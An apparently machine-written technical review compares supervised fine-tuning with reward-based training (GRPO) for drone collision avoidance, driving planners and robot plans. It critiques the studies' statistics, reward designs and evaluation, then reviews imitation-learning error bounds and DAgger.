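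The drone study used a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ for SFT, 20 times the $5\times10^{-6}$ it used for GRPO. This difference alone doesn't make the comparison unfair. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) also used $10^{-4}$ for SFT with LoRA, on models of 0.6 to 32 billion weights. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) ran GRPO with LoRA at only $10^{-6}$ and found that raising the rate gave no reliable gains and often made results worse.

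A more serious concern is that Sharifi and colleagues report one learning rate per method and no search over others. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) illustrates how much an untuned learning rate can lower accuracy. With PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, the best accuracy was 16.1% when the experimenters fixed the learning rate at $2\times10^{-5}$ and tuned only the batch size. Tuning the learning rate instead gave about 20.6% at each of three batch sizes. It is unknown whether a search would have helped GRPO more than SFT.

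### What the accuracy figures hide

For a drone, the worst error is accelerating when it should brake. Precision and recall would normally help to reveal this error. Precision for Decelerate is the share of the model's Decelerate answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true Decelerate cases in which the model answers Decelerate. Overall precision and recall are averages of these figures across the actions.

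The published figures have an odd pattern. Precision is 75% for all three models, although their accuracies are 27%, 88% and 53%. Their recalls are 20%, 66% and 40%, each three quarters of the model's accuracy after rounding.

A likely explanation, which the paper doesn't confirm, is that the scoring program put every wrong reply into a fourth class, "incorrect", and averaged over four classes. A wrong Accelerate would then not lower the precision for Accelerate, so each of the three real actions would have a precision of 100%. The fourth class would have a precision of zero, making the average 75% for any model. No test case belongs to the fourth class, so its recall would also count as zero, and average recall would be three quarters of the mean recall over the three real actions. That mean equals accuracy if the test set contains the three actions in equal numbers.

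The table would show the same figures if every error were a reply that named no action. In that case, the SFT model would never pick a wrong manoeuvre but would fail to answer 12% of the time. If some errors are wrong manoeuvres instead, the model may sometimes accelerate towards another drone, which has very different consequences for safety.

The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, suggests that the SFT model's errors may be concentrated in one action. If the model had caught 88% of the cases for each action, this scoring would have given an F1 score of 70%, but the published score is 69%. Assuming equal numbers of each action, 69% fits best if the model caught nearly all the cases for two actions and about two thirds for the third. This is weak evidence, because the difference is only one percentage point and could be partly due to rounding. But if the third action were Decelerate,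 the model would have failed to brake in about a third of the cases where the expert did. A table of the expert's actions against the model's replies, with a column for invalid ones, would show whether this happened.

### How much ten episodes can show

Traffic varies from one episode to the next, so an average over ten episodes is uncertain. If two models have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ over $n$ independent episodes each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

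$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{n}}.$$

In scenario A, the standard deviations for total NMACs are 0.8 for SFT and 0.5 for GRPO, so the standard error of the difference is 0.30. SFT's lead of 0.7 is about 2.3 standard errors. With ten episodes per model, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 2.1 standard errors roughly once in twenty comparisons. The table applies this calculation to every scenario. Positive numbers mean fewer NMACs for SFT, and the figures in brackets are the leads in standard errors.

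| Scenario | LLM–LLM | LLM–rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 (1.3) | 0.3 (1.3) | 0.7 (2.3) |
| B | 0.4 (1.6) | 0.7 (2.3) | 1.1 (2.5) |
| C | −0.2 (−0.8) | 0.6 (1.7) | 0.4 (1.2) |
| Average of the three | 0.2 (1.3) | 0.5 (3.1) | 0.7 (3.5) |

SFT's lead in total NMACs is suggestive in scenarios A and B and could easily be chance in C. No single scenario reaches the stricter threshold of about 2.7 standard errors that allows for three comparisons, but the lead averaged over all three is 3.5 standard errors. This is good evidence that this SFT model was safer than this GRPO model in this traffic. It is weaker evidence about the two methods, because the paper reports only one trained model for each, and a second training run might have produced a better or worse one.

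The evidence that GRPO improves coordination is much weaker. The difference in scenario C, 0.6 NMACs against 0.8, is less than one standard error, and in A and B the SFT drones had fewer NMACs with each other. Part of the difference in C may also be due to NMACs removing drones early. Sharifi and colleagues attribute the base model's short flight times to NMACs that ended flights early. If an NMAC removes a drone, as in the project with small networks, then GRPO's extra NMACs with rule-based drones left fewer LLM drones to meet each other. With 1.7 of the ten drones gone instead of 1.1, about 14% fewer pairs remain, which would account for roughly half of the difference if those removals came first.

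It is also uncertain whether GRPO is particularly weak around rule-based drones. Its deficit there is 3.1 standard errors on average, but this is only about 1.3 standard errors larger than its deficit among LLM drones.

The claim that both methods substantially improved on the base model also needs qualification. SFT improved substantially in every scenario, by at least 2.9 standard errors. GRPO did so in scenarios A and C, but in B it averaged 3.0 NMACs against the base model's 3.4, a difference of one standard error.

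All of this arithmetic uses the published standard deviations, some of which can't be right. A fraction between 0 and 1 varies most when every value is either 0 or 1, so for a mean of 0.05 over ten episodes, the largest possible standard deviation is about 0.23. The paper gives 0.58 for the base model in scenario C. Its figures for the base model in A and B also exceed their limits of 0.34 and 0.42. Perhaps the researchers calculated that column differently from the others.

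The success rates don't match the NMAC counts either. An NMAC between two LLM drones causes at most two flights to fail, and an NMAC between an LLM drone and a rule-based drone causes at most one. In scenario B, GRPO's counts of 1.3 and 1.7 therefore account for at most 4.3 failures among ten drones. That implies a success rate of at least 0.57, but the published rate is 0.27. Three drones per episode may have avoided every NMAC but never finished, perhaps because they stopped in the lane. According to the poster, the base model flew so cautiously that it congested the airspace. If GRPO's drones did the same, the NMAC counts understate how badly they flew.

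### How many episodes a firm verdict needs

If the true difference equals the observed one, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level with about

$$n=\frac{7.85\,(s_1^2+s_2^2)}{d^2}$$

episodes per model, where $d$ is the difference. For total NMACs, that is about 15 episodes in scenario A, 13 in B and 56 in C. To confirm GRPO's advantage among LLM drones in C would take about 120. If the true difference were half as large, each number would be four times as high.

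The number of episodes needed to tell two policies apart grows quickly as the policies become safer. Suppose one policy averages 0.01 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) per episode and another averages twice that, and the events occur independently. Distinguishing them would take about 2,400 episodes per policy.

At some point a test may produce no NMACs at all. If each episode has a probability $p$ of containing one, the chance of $n$ clean episodes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and using $\ln 0.05\approx-3$ gives

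$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

as the 95% upper limit. This is the *rule of three*. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to doctors reading reports of operations without complications, for samples of more than 30. For ten clean episodes, the exact limit is 26%, so a perfect result in a test the size of the drone study's would be compatible with an NMAC in every fourth episode. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean episodes, and a single NMAC among them raises the requirement to about 4,700.

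An experiment from Amazon's drone-delivery business makes a firmer comparison. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026) compares two hand-written formulas for avoiding crewed aircraft. One steers the drone directly away from the point where the other aircraft should pass closest. The other steers it away from the plane containing both flight directions, because a camera measures an aircraft's bearing much more accurately than its distance, and the errors tend to lie in that plane.

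The researchers simulated 10,000 encounters, most of them near misses or worse, and ran each one once without avoidance and once with each formula. Everything else was identical, including the random errors of the simulated sensor. There were 980 collisions without avoidance, 81 when steering away from the point, and 34 when steering away from the plane.

Because the encounters were matched, the researchers could ignore those in which both formulas had the same outcome. Only the first formula led to a collision in 56 encounters, and only the second did in 9. If the formulas were equally good, these 65 encounters would split like coin tosses, and a split this uneven would occur about twice in a billion tries. The same test, called McNemar's exact test, could never be very sensitive with ten episodes, because a significant result would require at least six in which the same policy had an NMAC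 and the other didn't.

Callari and colleagues also counted the collisions that avoidance caused in encounters that would have been harmless if the drone had flown straight on. There were 48 with the first formula and 9 with the second. The drone study has no equivalent count because it didn't include a fleet that always holds its speed.

However, the ranking reversed when the researchers halved the vertical space available for manoeuvres. In that test, 8.8% of the original collisions remained under the first formula and 12.7% under the second.

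### A fairer rerun

A new comparison between SFT and GRPO on drones could keep the simulator, the rules and the model. It would need to change most of the rest:

- GRPO should run both from the base model and from an SFT warm start. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* offers a pattern, with a single pass of SFT on part of the data before GRPO. Further SFT on the remaining data would be the natural competitor.
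- Each method needs its own search over learning rates, and GRPO should also have larger groups, since the researchers themselves blame the group size. Results at equal computing time would show whether GRPO's extra hours are worth spending.
- The reward should drop the comparison of whole replies, which can favour Accelerate over Hold when the right answer is Decelerate.
- A second GRPO model should learn from the separation that follows each action in the simulator. SFT should then get labels from the same source, by taking the best-scoring of the three actions. Otherwise GRPO might win simply because it had better information.
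- Fleets flown entirely by the rules, and fleets that always hold their speed, should fly the same scenarios. The poster lists comparisons with rule-based and reinforcement learning methods as future work.
- Several training runs per method would show how much of a difference is due to luck in training.
- All the policies should face the same routes and starting times. If two policies' results then had a correlation of 0.5, the test would need only about half as many episodes.
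- The report should give errors by action, invalid replies and drones that never finished, as well as the distance that counts as an NMAC.

The language-model study doesn't state what distance it counts as a near mid-air collision (NMAC). For crewed aircraft, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) defines an NMAC as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically (about 152 and 30 metres), and says fewer than one in ten is thought to be an actual collision. Researchers have proposed smaller limits for small drones. The choice of limit can make a policy look much safer or more dangerous.

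Computing time is not a serious obstacle. If each drone decides every three seconds, as in the project with small networks, an eight-minute episode with ten LLM drones requires 1,600 decisions, which would take a little over five minutes at 0.2 seconds each. Running 120 episodes for both models would take about 21 hours, roughly as long as training them took. The 3,000 clean episodes needed to show a rate below one in 1,000 would take about 11 days.

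## Rewards that check rules or outcomes in driving and robot planning

In the drone experiment, SFT outperformed training with a reward that only repeated the expert's labels. In November 2026, Dagda and colleagues reported the opposite ranking for a simulated car, using a reward that could rate an action above the expert's. Other projects in driving and robot planning have also added a reward stage after imitation, and this usually improved whatever the reward measured. It is less clear whether it made the policies safer in other respects, or whether the gains required reinforcement learning.

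### Three rules from the Highway Code

Dagda and colleagues took their demonstrations from a rule-based driver in CARLA that follows a planned route and reacts to red lights and obstacles ahead. They recorded about 20,000 images and used 80% of them for SFT. A two-billion-parameter vision-language model learned over four passes to reproduce the driver's throttle and steering and to write a short explanation of each scene. They then trained this model for 15 more passes with GRPO, GDPO or Dr. GRPO.

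The reward covers three duties, which the researchers had to quantify themselves. For speed, a program sets separate limits for the road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility, and the car must stay below the lowest. For following distance, the program multiplies a base stopping distance by the largest of several factors, such as the one for a slippery road. For yielding, the car passes if it starts to slow down when a pedestrian or cyclist has priority, whether or not it would stop in time.

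Each rule's score ranges from −1, for breaking the rule in every frame where it applies, to +1, for following it in all of them.

| Measure | SFT | GRPO | GDPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall pass rate | 92.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% | 97.6% |
| Speed score | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Following-distance score | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Yielding score | −1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Average throttle error (% of full throttle) | 47.4 | 21.2 | 20.8 | 19.2 |

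Compliance with the speed rule on icy roads rose from 43.6% to 100%. The overall pass rates of the three reward-trained versions are too close to tell apart, since each varied by about half a point over three runs. Dr. GRPO leads most clearly in yielding.

Dagda and colleagues attribute the gains to faults in the demonstrations, which did not always obey the rules. If the expert applies 60% throttle while a pedestrian has priority, SFT moves the model towards 60%. In the reward stage, the model samples four throttle values around its own prediction, and any value low enough to slow the car scores about two points more than the others. The model can therefore learn to slow down even though no demonstration showed it.

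Following distance hardly improved. The researchers attribute this to its dependence on what other vehicles do over a longer period. The way the reward scores candidates probably also contributes. The checker projects each candidate only a short way ahead, and over half a second, even braking at 3 metres per second squared changes the gap by less than 40 centimetres. If the car is already several metres too close, all four candidates break the rule and get the same rule score. As in the all-wrong groups described earlier, the scores then don't show which candidate is safer.

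### The imitation penalty

For a candidate action $a$ and the expert's action $a^*$, the full reward is

$$R = R_{\text{rule}} - \lambda\,\lVert a-a^*\rVert^2,$$

with $\lambda=1$ in the car project. Besides discouraging needless stops, the penalty tells the model what to do in the many frames where all four candidates satisfy the rules.

The reward averages the rule scores, so the policy has less room to depart from the expert when more rules apply. When only one rule applies, passing it instead of failing adds 2.05 points, which outweighs any change in throttle because that can lower the reward by at most 1 point. When all three apply, passing each one adds only about 0.68. If the expert is at 90% throttle, cutting it to zero lowers the reward by 0.81, so a policy that maximises this reward may keep going when it should yield to a pedestrian. Adding the rule scores instead of averaging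 them would remove the problem.

The penalty also discourages safety margins. Among candidates that pass every check, the one closest to the expert scores highest, so when the expert is fast, training pushes the policy towards the highest speed that still passes. Sampling noise offsets this a little, because a policy at the limit would often sample actions beyond it. A developer who wants a larger margin has to write it into the rule.

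The penalty matters for another reason, too. The model samples its candidates by adding random noise to its predicted action $\mu$. If the noise has a fixed covariance $\Sigma$, the expected penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a-a^*\rVert^2=\lVert \mu-a^*\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma .$$

The last term is constant, and the rest is the same squared error that SFT minimised for actions. The reward stage therefore continued the imitation training and also added the rules.

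### Would more imitation have done as well?

The SFT model copied its expert poorly. Its throttle differed from the expert's by 47% of the full range on average. Dr. GRPO reduced this error to 19%, bringing the policy much closer to the demonstrations, whereas a stage that only corrected the expert's faults should have moved it further away.

The SFT model's errors must also have been similar in size in nearly every frame. Their root mean square, which gives large errors extra weight, was 48.3%, barely above their average of 47.4%. Errors like these would result if the model held the throttle near half while the expert switched between none and full, which would mean it had hardly learned to use the throttle. Such a model would also never slow down for a pedestrian, even if the demonstrations showed the expert doing so.

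Dagda and colleagues report that the SFT loss levelled off, but this may not mean that training was complete. The loss adds the error in throttle and steering to the loss on every token of the written explanation. The explanation probably makes up most of the sum, so the total can level off while the error in the controls stays large.

An experiment that removed one rule at a time from the reward gives another reason for doubt. The model trained with Dr. GRPO violated the yielding rule in 6.1% of cases when that rule was removed, 5.4% when the speed rule was removed, and 4.4% when the distance rule was removed, compared with zero under the full reward. The paper doesn't state whether these percentages cover only frames where the yielding rule applies. If they do, training without any yielding reward still removed nearly all of the SFT model's yielding violations, and the improvement would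 come mostly from the penalty or from a general tendency to slow down.

The comparison needs an SFT model trained for as long as the SFT and reward stages combined. A run of the reward stage with the penalty but no rules would also help. Either control might not match the rule-rewarded model, because the reward stage used a learning rate 20 times lower than SFT, so its 15 passes may not have changed the model more than the original four. The expert's pass rate would be the easiest figure to add, since the checker could score the recorded actions directly. If the expert passed most of the yielding checks, the SFT model's failures would be due to not learning from the demonstrations rather than to faults in them.

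The test favours the reward-trained models. The program that computed the reward also graded the results, using the same approximate equation of motion. The descriptions of the test scenes came from a vision-language model like the one used in training. If that model misses a pedestrian, no yielding rule applies, so the car cannot fail it. The model may also report hazards that aren't there. The researchers list clear and rainy weather among the conditions they recorded, but not ice, so some of the "icy" roads may have been wet.

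The test was open-loop, so it could not show the drawbacks of caution. When driving straight, the Dr. GRPO model braked in 38.7% of frames, compared with about 30% for GRPO and GDPO, and accelerated in 4%, compared with about 10%. The model may be reacting sensibly to hazards, or it may be driving slowly enough to obstruct the traffic behind it. Finding out would require a closed-loop test, which the researchers leave to future work.

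Despite these doubts, the result does not contradict the drone study, where GRPO had neither new information in its reward nor a warm start.

### Punishing collisions directly

*WorldRFT* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of training more closely, though its planner contains no language model. The planner takes images from six cameras and predicts where the car should be at each half second over the next three seconds. The data come from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. The planner first learned to match the paths of the human drivers. The researchers then trained it further with GRPO, using groups of ten paths. Each point on a path received a reward of −1 if the car would hit another road user there and 0 otherwise. Several extra terms kept the new policy close to the one learned from the human drivers.

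| Planner | Average path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.47 m | 0.15% |
| Further supervised training | 0.48 m | 0.10% |
| Reward-based training | 0.48 m | 0.05% |

The equal path errors show why imitation metrics are a weak guide to safety. These metrics score a path half a metre from the human driver's the same whether it leads towards an empty lane or a parked lorry, while a collision reward distinguishes the two.

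The halved collision rate reflects only about three fewer collisions, down from six, in nuScenes' 6,019 validation samples, averaged over predictions one, two and three seconds ahead. Changing the GRPO group size from 10 to 5 or 15 raised the rate to 0.08% or 0.07%, increases equal to 60% and 40% of the improvement over supervised training. Yang and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between repeated runs. They say the supervised version used "the same safety-aware loss" but don't explain how it learned from a reward that only records whether a collision happens, so it's unclear whether the two versions had the same information.

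### Robot plans that a program can verify

The case for reward-based training is stronger in tasks where a computer can check a whole plan exactly. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to plan in four simple worlds where a robot stacks blocks, ferries cars, carries objects between rooms or collects spanners to tighten nuts. Each problem has a starting state, a goal and safety constraints. For example, one block must be on the table before another, or the robot may never use a certain gripper.

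OPTIC, a conventional planning program, produced the demonstrations, and a validator called VAL confirmed that each one reached its goal safely. After SFT on these plans, the model sampled eight plans per problem in the GRPO stage and VAL determined the reward:

| Result of the check | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaches the goal safely | 1.0 |
| Safe, but does not reach the goal | −0.4 to −0.1 |
| Attempts an action that is impossible at that point | −0.6 to −0.3 |
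| Breaks a safety constraint | −0.9 to −0.6 |
| Unreadable plan | −1.0 |

Within each range, a plan scores more the further it gets before failing, or the more of its goals it achieves. Two failed plans therefore usually get different rewards, so fewer groups have identical rewards, which leave the model nothing to learn from. The researchers measured progress against the length of OPTIC's plan rather than the model's own, because a model could otherwise raise its score by writing shorter plans. They also began with easy problems and gradually added harder ones.

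On 50 unseen problems from each world, the averages were as follows. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Stage | Success | Safety violations | Impossible actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Pretrained | 1 | 11.5 | 60 |
| Qwen3-14B | SFT | 87 | 4 | 8 |
| Qwen3-14B | SFT, then GRPO | 95.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Llama-8B | Pretrained | 0 | 4 | 40.5 |
| Llama-8B | SFT | 72 | 6.5 | 18 |
| Llama-8B | SFT, then GRPO | 85.5 | 2 | 11 |

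Llama's pretrained version seems to break fewer safety constraints than its SFT version only because most of its plans fail for other reasons first. A third model, Mistral-7B, was trained only on block stacking. Its success rate rose from 0% to 66% after SFT and 82% after GRPO, and its safety violations fell from 10% after SFT to 4% after GRPO.

SFT accounts for most of the success, but the reward stage reduced safety violations. Across the Qwen and Llama models, they fell from 21 in 400 plans to 5, which is unlikely to be chance.

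As in the car project, the same checker gave the reward and graded the test. This matters less here because VAL traces each plan exactly through the simplified world, without estimating anything. Its results are correct as long as the written constraints describe what is dangerous. The researchers also ran a safe plan on a small robot arm without a collision, while a plan that broke the constraint made the blocks collide. This shows that the constraint corresponds to a physical danger, but it was a single demonstration.

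The task also suits reward-based training in a way that the drone task did not. A problem can have many valid plans. SFT teaches the model to reproduce one of them, whereas VAL accepts them all. Finding a plan can also be much harder than checking it. On a separate set of difficult block problems, OPTIC solved only 22 of 48 within five minutes, although checking a finished plan takes one pass through its steps. Under Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis about generation and verification, online training should help in this situation.

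Again, no SFT model received equal extra training. According to the main text, Fan and colleagues used 500 problems per world for SFT and another 500 for GRPO, but according to an appendix, both stages used the same 500. If the main text is right, the final models were trained on twice as many problems as the SFT models. OPTIC had already solved all of these problems, so SFT could have used them too.

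A robot could also run the checker before it moves. Fan and colleagues tried this with SafePilot, a program that detects errors in a plan and has the model try again. It raised the final Qwen model's success rate from 95.5% to 97.5%. The pretrained model reached only 25% with SafePilot, so the checker can't replace training. Fan and colleagues don't report results for the SFT model with SafePilot, which would show how much of the GRPO stage's benefit a run-time check could replace.

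### Gains on the reward's own measure

Research on NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, includes results for several models before and after reward training. Given a recorded scene, a model plans a path for the next four seconds, and other road users move as they did in the recording. The benchmark's score, PDMS, runs from 0 to 100. It combines progress, time to collision and comfort, and multiplies the result by terms for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, so a serious collision reduces the score to zero.

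In *GWMDriveVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured ReCogDrive, Qwen-Drive and NoRD with the same procedure. In *DynVLA*, Shang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained models built on EMU3 and Qwen2.5-VL, with and without a step in which the model predicts how the scene will change, in a short sequence of tokens, before choosing a path.

| Model | PDMS after imitation | PDMS after reward training |
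|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2 billion parameters | 86.4 | 90.7 |
| Qwen-Drive | 88.0 | 90.5 |
| NoRD | 76.6 | 85.8 |
| EMU3, path only | 85.6 | 88.7 |
| EMU3, prediction first | 87.2 | 91.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, path only | 85.3 | 88.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, prediction first | 86.6 | 91.0 |

Reward training raised every model's score. Too little imitation is less likely to explain the gains here than in the car project. Fu and colleagues trained their own version of ReCogDrive by imitation for 128 passes through the data, and GRPO still added more than four points. Most of the gain came from staying on the road and making better progress.

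The gain in Shang and colleagues' experiment was larger when the model predicted the scene first, about 4.5 points compared with 3.1. They argue that the compact prediction gives reward training a better basis for improving the final action. This fits the earlier point that rewards can help more when a model writes something before it decides.

However, Shang and colleagues used PDMS itself as the main part of the reward, and ReCogDrive's reward comes from the same score. Fu and colleagues show that training on such a reward can make the ride less comfortable. They rescored four pairs of models with a later version of the benchmark, which also measures whether a car's successive plans agree. A car that keeps changing its plan gives its passengers a jerky ride. For two ReCogDrive pairs, the score for agreement fell from above 85 before reward training to 27.5 and 21.5 afterwards, and for Qwen-Drive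 it fell from 63.7 to 19.7. The new overall score also fell by 3.8 to 6.1 points in these three pairs, although PDMS had risen. The fourth pair, NoRD, had no large loss of comfort.

So the choice of metric can reverse the ranking of imitation and reward training for the same two models. Imitation kept the plans consistent without anyone specifying consistency as a goal, because human drivers rarely change course every half second. Reward training preserves a quality like this only if the designer includes it in the reward or keeps the policy close enough to the demonstrations. ReCogDrive's training included a term that pulled the policy towards an imitation-trained model, but the term was too weak to preserve comfort.

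Fu and colleagues also blurred or darkened the camera images. After reward training, these changes lowered Qwen-Drive's score by about one point less than before, and NoRD's by about half a point more. For a planner already trained on blurred and dark images, GRPO increased the average drop from 0.38 points to 0.84. After GRPO, this planner made more progress on blurred images but had more collisions and smaller safety margins. Its training reward gave progress twice the weight that the benchmark does, which may have encouraged this behaviour.

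### Using the score without reinforcement learning

The strongest counter-evidence comes from *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes its planner as trained by imitation only. The paper reports a PDMS of 94.2 for the planner, higher than every reward-trained model in the table, while human drivers score 94.8. On another set of unusual driving situations, scored by human raters' preferences, the planner reached 8.110, slightly ahead of the best reward-trained competitor at 8.075.

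The planner has no language model. It proposes 64 paths, examines the parts of the camera images that each path passes through, and picks the path with the highest predicted score. Imitation trains only the proposals. During training, the benchmark's program scores all 64 paths, and a scoring network is trained with supervised learning to predict those scores. At test time, the planner has to rely on the network's predictions.

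This planner therefore learns from outcomes as well as from human drivers, so it shows that a planner can benefit from an outcome score without reinforcement learning, but not that copying an expert is enough. The choice among paths seems to matter a great deal. Giving only the scoring network image information from along each path raised PDMS from 88.2 to 92.6, compared with 90.4 when only the network that proposes the paths had that information.

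The comparison can't show which training method is better, because the planners also differ in their cameras, networks and the number of paths they consider. A drone model could likewise learn to predict a simulator's score for each of its three actions.

The ranking changes again in a closed-loop test. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA, Sun and colleagues' planner gets a driving score of 72.2. Fu and colleagues list MindDrive, a driving model built on a language model, at 75.9 after imitation and 78.0 after reward training in the simulator. This 2.1-point gain is the only one in this section from a policy whose actions affected the situations it faced later in the drive.

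## Errors that build up over a whole run

An open-loop test scores one decision at a time, but in flight each decision changes the next situation. A mistake can lead to traffic unlike anything in the policy's training data, where another mistake is more likely.

Suppose a drone of the faster type is gaining on a slower one at 10 metres per second. The rule-based expert starts to brake when the gap reaches the safety distance. Braking at 1.71 metres per second squared, the drone matches the other's speed after about six seconds, and the gap shrinks by 29 metres in that time. If a learned policy outputs Hold instead of Decelerate at the safety distance, and its next decision comes three seconds later, the gap has shrunk by 30 metres and the drone is still gaining at 10 metres per second. The expert would have matched speeds before the gap became that small, so its log has few examples, if any,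 of a drone so close and closing so fast, and the policy has had little training in how to recover.

The SFT drone policy agreed with the expert in 88% of held-out cases. If its disagreements were independent, it would agree 20 times in a row with probability $0.88^{20}$, or about 8%. Many disagreements are harmless, though. A flight of 100 decisions would contain about 12 disagreements, yet 52% to 77% of the SFT drones finished without a near mid-air collision, depending on the scenario.

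The errors are also unlikely to be independent. A policy that wrongly holds its speed will probably get a similar prompt at the next step and hold again. More flights would then be free of errors than the 8% figure suggests, but the errors that do occur would last longer, and a drone that brakes four steps late is in more danger than one that brakes one step late four separate times.

### The classical bounds

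Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost of plain imitation can grow with the square of the run's length. Suppose that each of $T$ steps costs between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost of a run. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the learner $\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ in a state that the expert visits. Then

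$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon .$$

The probability that the learner makes its first mistake at a given step is at most about $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, it then incurs a loss of 1 at that step and every later one. Summing over all steps gives $\varepsilon\,(T+(T-1)+\dots+1)$, which is never more than $T^2\varepsilon$.

With an error rate of one in 1,000, the bound allows an extra cost of 0.4 over 20 steps and 25.6 over 160 steps. With the drone policy's error rate of 12%, the bound over 20 steps is 48, which is too high to be useful because the total cost over 20 steps cannot exceed 20.

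Some tasks do show quadratic growth. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) cite one in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the previous item. By their formula, a learner that errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous item can make about 29 mistakes in 100 steps when it relies on its own predictions.

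They also give a better bound for a learner whose error rate is $\varepsilon$ in the states that it visits itself:

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon .$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, $u$ stays small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the run's length. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than the quadratic one. A drone that brakes late with plenty of room can recover, but one that accelerates towards a crossing drone at short range may not be able to.

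### When plain imitation avoids the problem

The quadratic bound describes the worst case. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that imitation can do much better when it uses the log loss, the same loss as SFT. If $J$ now stands for total reward instead of cost, their bound for the learned policy $\hat\pi$ is

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

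with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the learner chooses among, and $n$ is the number of complete expert runs in the data. The length of the run does not appear. With a million possible policies, $R=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, 1,000 expert runs limit the loss to 0.14, whether a run has 20 steps or 2,000.

The proof is based on whole runs instead of single steps. Until the learner first disagrees with the expert, the two behave identically, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is the same whichever is in control. The learner loses at most $R$ in a run, and only if the run contains a disagreement. Minimising the log loss over every step of a run also maximises the likelihood of the whole run, so standard results on maximum likelihood limit the chance of a disagreement.

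The result depends on several assumptions:

- The model must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly.
- It must use the same parameters at every step, as a language model does. With separate parameters for each step, $\ln|\Pi|$ grows with the run's length.
- The total reward must have a limit that does not depend on the length. If every step can earn up to 1, then $R=T$ and the loss grows linearly.
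- The expert must be deterministic. With a random expert, the loss shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. If every step can also earn a reward, the number of runs needed can grow with the square of the length.

Foster and colleagues also proved that, when a policy shares its parameters across steps, consulting the expert during training cannot improve on this bound in general. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, they scaled the rewards to remove the effect of run length, and found that the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's did not grow with longer runs. They caution that the theory may miss practical considerations, such as a model that cannot represent the expert.

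The drone project meets only some of these conditions. A language model shares its parameters across steps, and if a flight counts as either a success or a failure, $R=1$. However, the rules settle some ties at random, and the prompt may omit information that the rules use. If a flight lasts about 100 decisions, the 38,000 training pairs come from only about 380 flights, and flights in the same episode are not independent. Most importantly, at the measured error rate nearly every flight contains a disagreement, so an argument based on the chance of having none offers little reassurance.

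### Why GRPO on recorded prompts has the same weakness

Reward-based training does not remove covariate shift when the prompts come from recorded expert runs, because the model's actions do not affect the situations it sees next in training. Both Sharifi and colleagues and Dagda and colleagues used such prompts. Even if all four sampled replies to a drone prompt were Accelerate, the next logged prompt still described the gap left by the expert's braking.

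A better reward can even widen the mismatch between the expert's log and the situations the policy will face, because the mismatch grows as the policy improves on its expert. The version of the car policy that followed the rules best also braked more often than the other reward-trained versions. A car that drives more cautiously than the expert will tend to have larger gaps ahead and closer traffic behind, and the expert's log contains few such scenes.

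Multi-step training in a simulator removes this mismatch, apart from errors in the simulator. The model flies complete episodes, a program scores the outcomes, and training raises the probability of the decisions made in the better episodes. The policy can then learn to recover from its own mistakes, and the reward can include a penalty for a collision that happens a minute after the decision that caused it.

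Training on whole episodes takes much more computation than training on recorded prompts. If one eight-minute episode with ten language-model drones takes a little over five minutes to run, a group of four takes about 21 minutes. GRPO training on 38,000 recorded prompts took 14 hours, which would be enough for only about 40 such groups, even if updates took no time. Processing several prompts at once would make the episodes run faster.

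The reward also carries less information. If a program gives each episode a single score, that score applies equally to all 1,600 decisions, so one fatal mistake counts against the good decisions around it. Smaller penalties at every step, like those in the separate project with small drone networks, make it easier to tell which decision caused the failure.

### DAgger

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) keeps the expert's labels but collects them in situations that the learner reaches itself. For the drones, the algorithm of Ross and colleagues would work as follows:

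1. The rules fly the drones, and SFT trains a first policy on the log.
2. That policy flies the drones in the simulator, and a program records every state they reach.
3. The rules label each of these states with the action that they would have chosen.
4. The new pairs join the old ones, and SFT trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developers keep the policy that does best in validation.

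After braking late, the drone is too close and still gaining. The rules label that state Decelerate, so the next policy has an example of how to recover.

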